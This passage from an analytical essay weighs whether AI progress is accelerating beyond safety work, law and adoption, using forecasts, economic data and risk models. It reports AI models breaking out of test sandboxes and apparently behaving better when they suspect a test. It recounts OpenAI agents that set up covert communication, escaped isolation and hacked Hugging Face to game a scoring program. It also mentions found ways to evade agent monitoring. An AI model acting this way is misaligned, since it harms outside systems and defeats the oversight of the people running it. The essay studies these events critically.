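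The comparison with TasteVal is still informative because both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8. In TasteVal, the model scored 0.84, meaning it used computing time almost as well as the best human expert. When it was given an open question and no score, it produced papers that experts found unpublishable. A weak model therefore cannot fully explain the failure, and much depends on whether the research has a clear target.

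How much this limits the feedback loop depends on how much of AI development is like TasteVal and how much is like a NeurIPS paper. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the design behind today's language models come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work even if it never writes a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

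### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects the effect to weaken with each round. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than explosive.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers have to balance many at once. A model can improve on the measure used in training without becoming more useful. He says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers the excitement about automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but the technology never changed his job.

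Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, and somebody has to give them work. He asks how many people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August, while the top tenth were using more than $7,000, so most researchers had apparently not found a way to direct agents on that scale. He thinks managers will keep control of the most expensive computing and will argue about who gets it.

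These frictions are real, but they don't settle whether progress will accelerate. In the model, friction lowers s. If r were 1.4 and friction lowered s from 1 to 0.8, r × s would be 1.12, and the loop would still sustain itself. Lambert gives good reasons to think that s is below 1 but doesn't estimate how far below. His argument about supervision also gets weaker if AI learns to assign the tasks, although he expects the models to run into the same difficulty.

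### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress meant growth in "effective compute", which combines increases in computing power with improvements in software. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

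The forecasters then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, at 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. That is true, but if the experts meant their answers literally, they thought a threefold acceleration would be unlikely even if AI could beat people at month-long research projects. With eight people, the median may also be unreliable. The experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

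The two groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chances of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The pilot predates most of the evidence from inside the companies, so its percentages are out of date, but the disagreement about consequences may persist.

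### The result that would settle it

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion that every AI system in a series must help build a next one that can make further progress more easily. This means that an improvement of similar size takes less work, or that the same resources produce a larger one. Faster progress in calendar time is not enough, because a company can achieve that by hiring more people and buying more chips.

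A company could test this directly. It would give similar research teams the same staff and computing power, randomly assign them older or newer models, and measure how much each team improved the efficiency of its software over several months. Repeating the experiment with each new generation would show how much research effort a more capable model adds. If the gain stayed above the threshold for several generations, after the easy improvements had been made, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. One generation would not be enough, because the speedup could be temporary. If AI did nearly all the research, computing power stayed fixed and each doubling still took longer than the last, Good's intelligence explosion would not be happening.

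Only the companies can run this experiment, and they have little reason to withhold their best model or computing power from half of their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for information that is easier to provide, including how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. Outsiders could also repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models and more papers. If the original authors began to accept the results, that would remove the best evidence against automated research.

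Waiting for proof has a drawback, though, because the experiment can produce a clear positive result only after several generations of AI have each sped up the research behind the next. By then, the acceleration would already have begun.

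## Whether safety work, law and everyday use keep up

The claim that AI progress is outrunning its safeguards is easier to check than a forecast of runaway self-improvement, because the safeguards already exist and people can see how well they work. They include training meant to make models behave well, the security of the computers around them, and the law. Some researchers would add the slow adoption of AI in everyday life, which gives people time to adapt before a new ability reaches them.

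### Whether alignment is improving

Anthropic tests whether its models stay within limits by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Five months later, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The newer model is also better at finding flaws in software, so alignment does not always get worse as capability grows.

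A rate of 3.1% is still high for a company that runs thousands of agents, since 1,000 runs under these conditions would produce about 31 breaches. The model may also behave worse in real use than it did in the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in the institute's own test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

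A model may suspect a test and still behave the same way. But if it behaves better when it suspects one, a fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that it has become safer or just better at recognising tests. Developers could find out which by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, but it suspects one in 96% of runs, which leaves few for comparison. Reading the model's written reasoning would help, though Jakub Pachocki says that method is getting less reliable too.

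Good behaviour in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but no better in separate audits. The researchers found a partial remedy when they instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task.

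Alignment work is therefore making progress, in some cases quickly. But researchers are much less able to predict whether a good score will hold in untested situations, which matter most when a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find the limits of their abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

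METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the central week at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had used an improvised message board and 700 that went on to join the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. By the time of the attack, the agents could generate the answers without solving the problems, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained this way. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's own version of the program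 did not include the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. The immediate harm was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

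OpenAI responded slowly despite early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff removed the access they knew about and let the tests resume. The managers handling that response did not know about the message board, which the agents had rebuilt by 8 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July.

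### A warning sign or poor engineering

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that the incident showed how far alignment efforts had fallen behind model development. The column also notes that OpenAI promises in its safety framework to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until adequate safeguards are in place. The author thought these agents seemed to have such abilities, but OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it agreed. OpenAI later said it had quarantined the research model and delayed its largest training runs.

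Many security specialists see the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary failure. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI put a model trained to attack software into an environment not designed for hostile code. Browser makers have long assumed that someone will eventually break out of their sandboxes, so they add further barriers and alarms. Recorded Future, a security company, makes a similar case in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attackers, and most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. If OpenAI had to weaken the model's safeguards for the test, it should have strengthened everything around the model. Yann LeCun took a similar view, blaming leaky sandboxes.

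Some of the disagreement is about language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a hugely popular account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. But Seth also thought the incident showed a need to "massively improve" testing and isolation, so someone can reject the talk of civilisations and still find the incident alarming.

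The engineers are right that better isolation would probably have prevented this break-in. But it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, which came partly from their training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools had become more frequent, and that training had then reinforced them. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and still returned to its goal. Engineers can strengthen the isolation, but the next model may be better at finding gaps in it.

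On pace, the two readings differ mainly about how fast safeguards can catch up. Engineers already know how to isolate computers, so a company with enough money and determination could fix its isolation within months. But nobody knows how to train a model to reliably give up on an impossible task instead of cheating, and more money may not produce a solution by any particular date.

Before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, as Barry (2026) points out for Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*. Precautions can therefore fall behind even an advance that people have foreseen. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

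Precautions have improved since then, mostly because of the failure. OpenAI has tightened isolation and uses much more computing power to monitor its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of that monitoring and reports several ways for an agent to avoid detection. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but it now monitors all of them for its most capable models. The security executive Katie Moussouris compares this way of learning to Marie Curie's work on radiation, which people learned to contain only after it had done harm.

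### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI now finds security flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. The review found that 217 of these flaws were marked as fixed and that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had been fixed.

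The true share may be higher, since many reports were probably recent and a maintainer can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But a large gap makes sense, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once to search for flaws, while somebody has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. Volunteers do this work for much widely used software.

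Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). AI can therefore speed up defence too, at least where an organisation has the staff to use it.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, with attackers still exploiting about 1.4% of flaws. If the total has more than doubled while that percentage has held steady, the number of flaws that attackers use has also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. However, a flaw that a friendly researcher reports is usually less dangerous than one that only a criminal knows about, so a long list of unrepaired flaws is partly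 a sign that defenders are looking.

Restrictions on AI can also hinder defenders. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models against the July attack, because the US government had made the companies limit their models' hacking abilities to guard against criminals. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. The attack had come from one of the two companies under those limits.

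### How the law compares with the models

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

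If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold by the first of the new dates, from 27 hours to around 270 (nearly seven working weeks), and about 50-fold by the second. At the older seven-month rate, they would grow more than threefold by the first date and more than sevenfold by the second. Neither trend is certain to last, but rules written in 2024 are very unlikely to fit the systems of 2028.

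The delay matters less for extreme risks than it may seem from these figures. The high-risk duties govern how people use AI in sensitive decisions, and they would not have prevented an accident during OpenAI's internal tests. Separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Legislators can also move faster on a narrow problem. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment did.

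The United States has relied on voluntary commitments, which company heads signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. That is very fast for a government, and only slightly longer than METR's doubling time. The government can move this quickly partly because nobody has to pass a law, but without a law, a company that breaks its promise may face no penalty.

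Governments can act within days when they already have the legal authority. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted the restrictions within weeks. But rules written for exports to foreign rivals do little to help officials decide whether a model is safe.

The sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI said in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website that advances were likely to exceed "the current speed of government action". They therefore asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, have outsiders verify it, and keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. It is unusual for legislators to ask an industry to restrain itself because their own work is too slow. The request depends on competing companies reaching an agreement,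 which most of them say they can't do without a government's help.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people who compare the speed of models with the speed of law are comparing the wrong things. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the four stages from invention to adaptation leave society decades to respond, even if the models improve in months. Narayanan's slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list what limits the speed of each stage:

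| Stage | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Making products | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and dangerous uses need caution | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

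A model that does well on tests can still be far from a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

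Slow adoption also slows invention. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of playing against itself, because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of improvement needed data from real roads, where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. They argue that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and will have to learn the rest by doing.

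Their argument about safety is separate, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that a reader can accept either without the other. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world, and expect people to keep that power. They argue that auditing, monitoring and limits on access can control an unaligned system. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, filtering incoming messages is more effective than building a model that refuses to write them. In the guide, they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect businesses to want this control, since an unpredictable AI system is a bad product.

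Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve at such tasks. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reduces their view to one prediction and one choice, either of which could be wrong. The prediction is that there is no fast route to an AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is not to give up supervision for the sake of speed.

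### What the economy shows so far

The economic half of the argument has held up well in 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Most of the gain did not reach customers. Other industries probably lose even more of it, because AI is strongest at programming and software companies can distribute their products instantly.

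Poor code is not the only possible reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of changes they proposed, and the firm did not later have to reverse a larger share of them. But someone still has to decide what is worth building, and customers do not have three times as many hours to use new software.

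US productivity and employment figures show no sudden change. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, during which AI time horizons grew many times over. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

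Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one American worker in 800, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or too low, because they may use AI to avoid hiring without laying anybody off. Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. For now, building AI may be creating more jobs than using it destroys, though the new jobs are of a different kind and go to different people.

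Narayanan and Kapoor's older figures help explain why so little has changed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That share of hours is presumably higher now, but the models of 2026 still did not transform the economy within months of their release.

These statistics can't show that the change will stay slow. National averages would look much the same shortly before a rapid transformation as they would if none were coming. They are also almost no use for judging dangers that don't depend on how many people use AI.

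### Danger before adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how soon AI matters, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but a study the group cites found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Adopting a general model that responds to plain language takes less training and reorganisation than adopting electric motors did.

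More importantly, the danger in the group's scenario depends most on adoption by the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the armed forces. AI companies have few rules to follow and know how to use their own models, so they don't have to wait for the rest of the economy. If AI speeds up research inside a laboratory, a very capable system could exist before most firms have finished adopting its predecessor.

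The AI Futures Project also disputes that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades because their software needed far more examples than a person does. A system that learned more from each example would need less time on the road, and there is no obvious reason for progress in that skill to stop at the human level. This is a strong objection to the idea of a permanent speed limit, but it doesn't show that AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager. Self-driving companies wrongly expected that for years.

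The group accepts that controls can work while AI is close to human level, and values them because they give people more time. It compares more capable systems to a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but a spy agency also has to ask whether its own employees are loyal. In the same way, people will eventually need AI that is on their side, however good their controls are.

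Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, made a more urgent version of this argument in November, speaking as a private citizen. He told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. By his own estimate, without any slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would emerge within a year. Few forecasters go so far. But if he is right about how such a system could arise, it could become dangerous before anyone outside the company adopted it.

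Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but in the July incident an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company, Hugging Face. One can reasonably defend their principle by saying that OpenAI had deployed the model when it let agents run with access to shared systems. But "deployment" then includes a test inside a laboratory, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers no protection from such a test, because the agents reached Hugging Face through networks that already connect nearly every organisation.

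The incident also counts against the idea that control is fairly easy. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and some of the world's best engineers, yet it took more than a week to notice the incident. But the controls that failed were weak, and the agents still achieved only a limited break-in. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that companies in a hurry will not build good controls in time than that good controls can't hold today's models.

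### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to the possibility of a sudden change. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said he took the possibility seriously but was not losing sleep over it, and that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

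If the framework holds only until a discontinuity, it can't reassure people who fear one. Narayanan and Kapoor now doubt that a discontinuity is near mainly because of empirical evidence, including Kapoor's finding that AI agents could not do open-ended research. Newer models could change that result.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), an essay of more than 13,000 words on the summer's incidents. They offer what they call a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety community, which they say has largely treated the events as a crisis for alignment. They take the incidents seriously and mention later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and had attacked a public software repository to try to upload malicious code. In October, Narayanan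 defended the distinction between intelligence and power on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

In November Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and consider resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected. They say that slowing change "can buy valuable time" but object to preserving present institutions for their own sake. For example, they say that if AI finds promising drugs faster than trials can test them, people should look for safe ways to speed up the trials.

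This is good advice, but resilience has to go through the same slow stages as everything else. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may also take years to replace the vulnerable software on its machines, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. An organisation's slowness protects people from changes that need its cooperation, but an attack doesn't need it, and the same slowness delays the repairs that would stop the attack.

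## Whether speed itself makes AI more dangerous

Even if AI is advancing fast, has surprised most experts, will soon advance faster still and is outpacing its safeguards, slower progress wouldn't necessarily be safer. It would be safer if people could use the extra time to redirect or stop AI development. If development is heading towards disaster and nobody acts to change its course, slower progress would only delay the disaster.

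### Reacting too late

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He was disputing a belief, common at the time, that whoever built a machine could always step in and correct it. Similarly, a driver has control of the car in theory, but may still hit a wall before he can react to what he sees.

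People therefore need to know in time that they should switch a machine off, as well as being able to do it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. He also imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for eight days before its own monitoring raised an alarm.

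How fast a machine works is different from how fast its makers improve it. A system that does a month's work in a minute will act faster than its supervisors can follow, even if it takes a century to build, so slower progress would not remove this danger. But Wiener also said that people's understanding of their machines should develop as fast as the machines' performance, and that depends on the pace of progress. His example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. People can come to understand such a program if they have years to study it before the next one arrives.

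Automatic safeguards solve the problem of slow human reactions because they can react as fast as the machines they guard. Stock exchanges, for example, use them to halt trading when prices fall too far. But the designers have to know in advance what a dangerous situation looks like, and with a new kind of AI they may not.

### Too little time to learn

Fast progress also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Suppose investigators need a year to find out why a model failed and develop a remedy. A company that releases a new generation every three years can apply what they learn to the next one. With a release every three months, four more generations will be out before the remedy is ready, and it may not suit them.

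Laws and institutions need time as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the past century's discoveries and inventions arrive within a decade. Governments took 23 years after the first atomic bomb to agree on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. At ten times the speed, they would have had less than two and a half years, while also dealing with every other invention of the period. AI might help officials draft a treaty sooner, but it can't make rival governments trust each other ten times as fast.

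Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known modern statement of the problem in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They argue that more computing power makes AI more capable but won't by itself solve the main safety problems, such as how to supervise a system that is good at producing false but convincing answers, or how to make it behave well in new situations. These problems need dedicated research and perhaps "leaps of progress", so nobody knows whether researchers can solve them in time.

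Bengio and his co-authors asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If so few people are working on safety, adding more could probably speed it up without anyone having to slow down the rest of AI. AI can help too. Anthropic's agents made more progress than two human researchers on a problem in alignment. But some safety work can't go faster, because finding out how a system behaves over a year of real use takes a year.

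### Why relative speed is what counts

Suppose AI will become capable enough to be dangerous in four years, and adequate safeguards will be ready in six. People are then exposed to that danger for two years. The table shows how different changes in speed affect this gap.

| Change | Dangerous capability | Adequate safeguards | Exposed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
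| Both twice as fast | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Capability four times as fast | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
| Both half as fast | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Capability half as fast | 8 years | 6 years | None |

The danger comes from capability moving faster than safeguards, which can happen at any overall pace. The time between a new capability and the safeguards for it gets shorter if everything speeds up and longer if everything slows down, so a slowdown that also held back safety research could do harm.

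This changes if part of the work on safeguards takes a fixed time. Suppose three of the six years are research that speeds up along with capability, and the other three are for passing laws, training inspectors and watching systems in use. If progress is k times as fast, dangerous capability arrives after 4/k years and safeguards after 3/k + 3, so the gap is

(3/k + 3) − 4/k = 3 − 1/k years

The gap is still two years at normal speed, but it is now two and a half years at double speed and only one year at half speed. It disappears at a third of normal speed. So the case for slowing down gets stronger as safety depends more on things nobody can hurry.

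The length of the gap isn't always the right measure of the danger, however. When both kinds of progress are twice as fast, the gap is half as long, but capability advances just as far during it. A shorter gap reduces the time criminals have to use a tool that nobody can defend against, but it doesn't reduce how capable a system somebody can build before the safeguards are ready.

Nobody knows when AI will reach certain capabilities, so Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect when it does. Strict requirements would apply soon if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. This could close the gap between capabilities and safeguards by delaying more capable AI until safeguards are ready, provided that tests detect dangerous abilities in time. Bengio and colleagues admit that current tests can show that a model has such an ability but can't reliably show that it doesn't.

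### State risk and transition risk

Going slowly is not always safe, because the world faces other dangers in the meantime. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk* adds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear weapons are an example, since every year with them brings another chance of war. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and people face it once, however long the move takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls this a *transition risk*. Building the first superintelligence would carry a transition risk, because the outcome depends largely on whether people can control it.

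Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year from causes that a safe superintelligence would end. If it takes 100 years to build one, the chance of surviving until then is 0.999^100, or 90.5%. If it takes 50 years, the chance is 95.1%. Suppose also that the 100-year route brings a 5% risk from the transition itself. Overall survival is then 90.5% × 95%, or about 86%. The 50-year route is better only if its transition risk is below about 9.6%, because 95.1% × 90.4% is also about 86%.

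Arriving 50 years sooner therefore justifies less than five extra percentage points of transition risk. Most people who want AI to slow down are asking for a delay of a few years, which would add much less background risk. A five-year delay adds about 0.5% in this example, and lowering the transition risk from 5.5% to 5% would offset that. But if the background danger were 1% a year, the 50-year route would be better than the 100-year one even with a transition risk of 42%. Whether a delay is safer depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. In 2014 Bostrom thought this danger was low compared with the risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book.

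### An economic case for going faster

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund, think that people who care about survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the danger each year depends only on the level of technology, A. If δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through it, then

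cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Doubling the speed halves the time the world spends at each dangerous level, so it halves the cumulative risk. Going backwards would not help. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

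Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to be more careful. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk would then rise with technology at first and later fall, and faster growth would make the safe period arrive sooner.

This reasoning applies to technology as a whole, and only if safeguards speed up with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the yearly risk is the level of technology, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which falls at the same rate however fast technology advances. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, but safeguards don't speed up with it, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is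 certain.

Wealth may not make rivals more careful either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the work, one reader objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. AI companies that cut corners because of their competitors have a similar motive.

The benefit of speed can also be small. In one of the paper's examples, the yearly danger is about 0.1%, and skipping ten years of technological development raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. If skipping those years meant building superintelligence with slightly worse safeguards, the added risk during the transition could easily exceed that gain.

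### When rushing makes a step riskier

For transition risk, the result depends on how the yearly danger changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ. Without any change in policy, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the number of years. Suppose the path to superintelligence has ten steps, and taking one step a year carries a yearly danger of 1%. The total risk is then about 9.5%. If developers take two steps a year, it becomes:

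| ζ | Yearly danger | Years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 5 | 7% |
| 1 | 2% | 5 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5 | 18% |

When ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, so speed doesn't change the total risk. When ζ is above 1, moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be below 1 if the same safeguard covers several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which protects against many biological experiments. It could be above 1 if the same few safety researchers have to check twice as many models, or if developers take a step before they have understood the last one. A value above 1 seems closer to what people inside the companies describe.

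In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage from the revision, quoted in 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), explains that this rate may still be finite, because beyond some point the extra transition risk outweighs the reduction in state risk. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, which is different from delaying the most powerful AI models for a few years while other technology continues to advance.

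### What delay would cost

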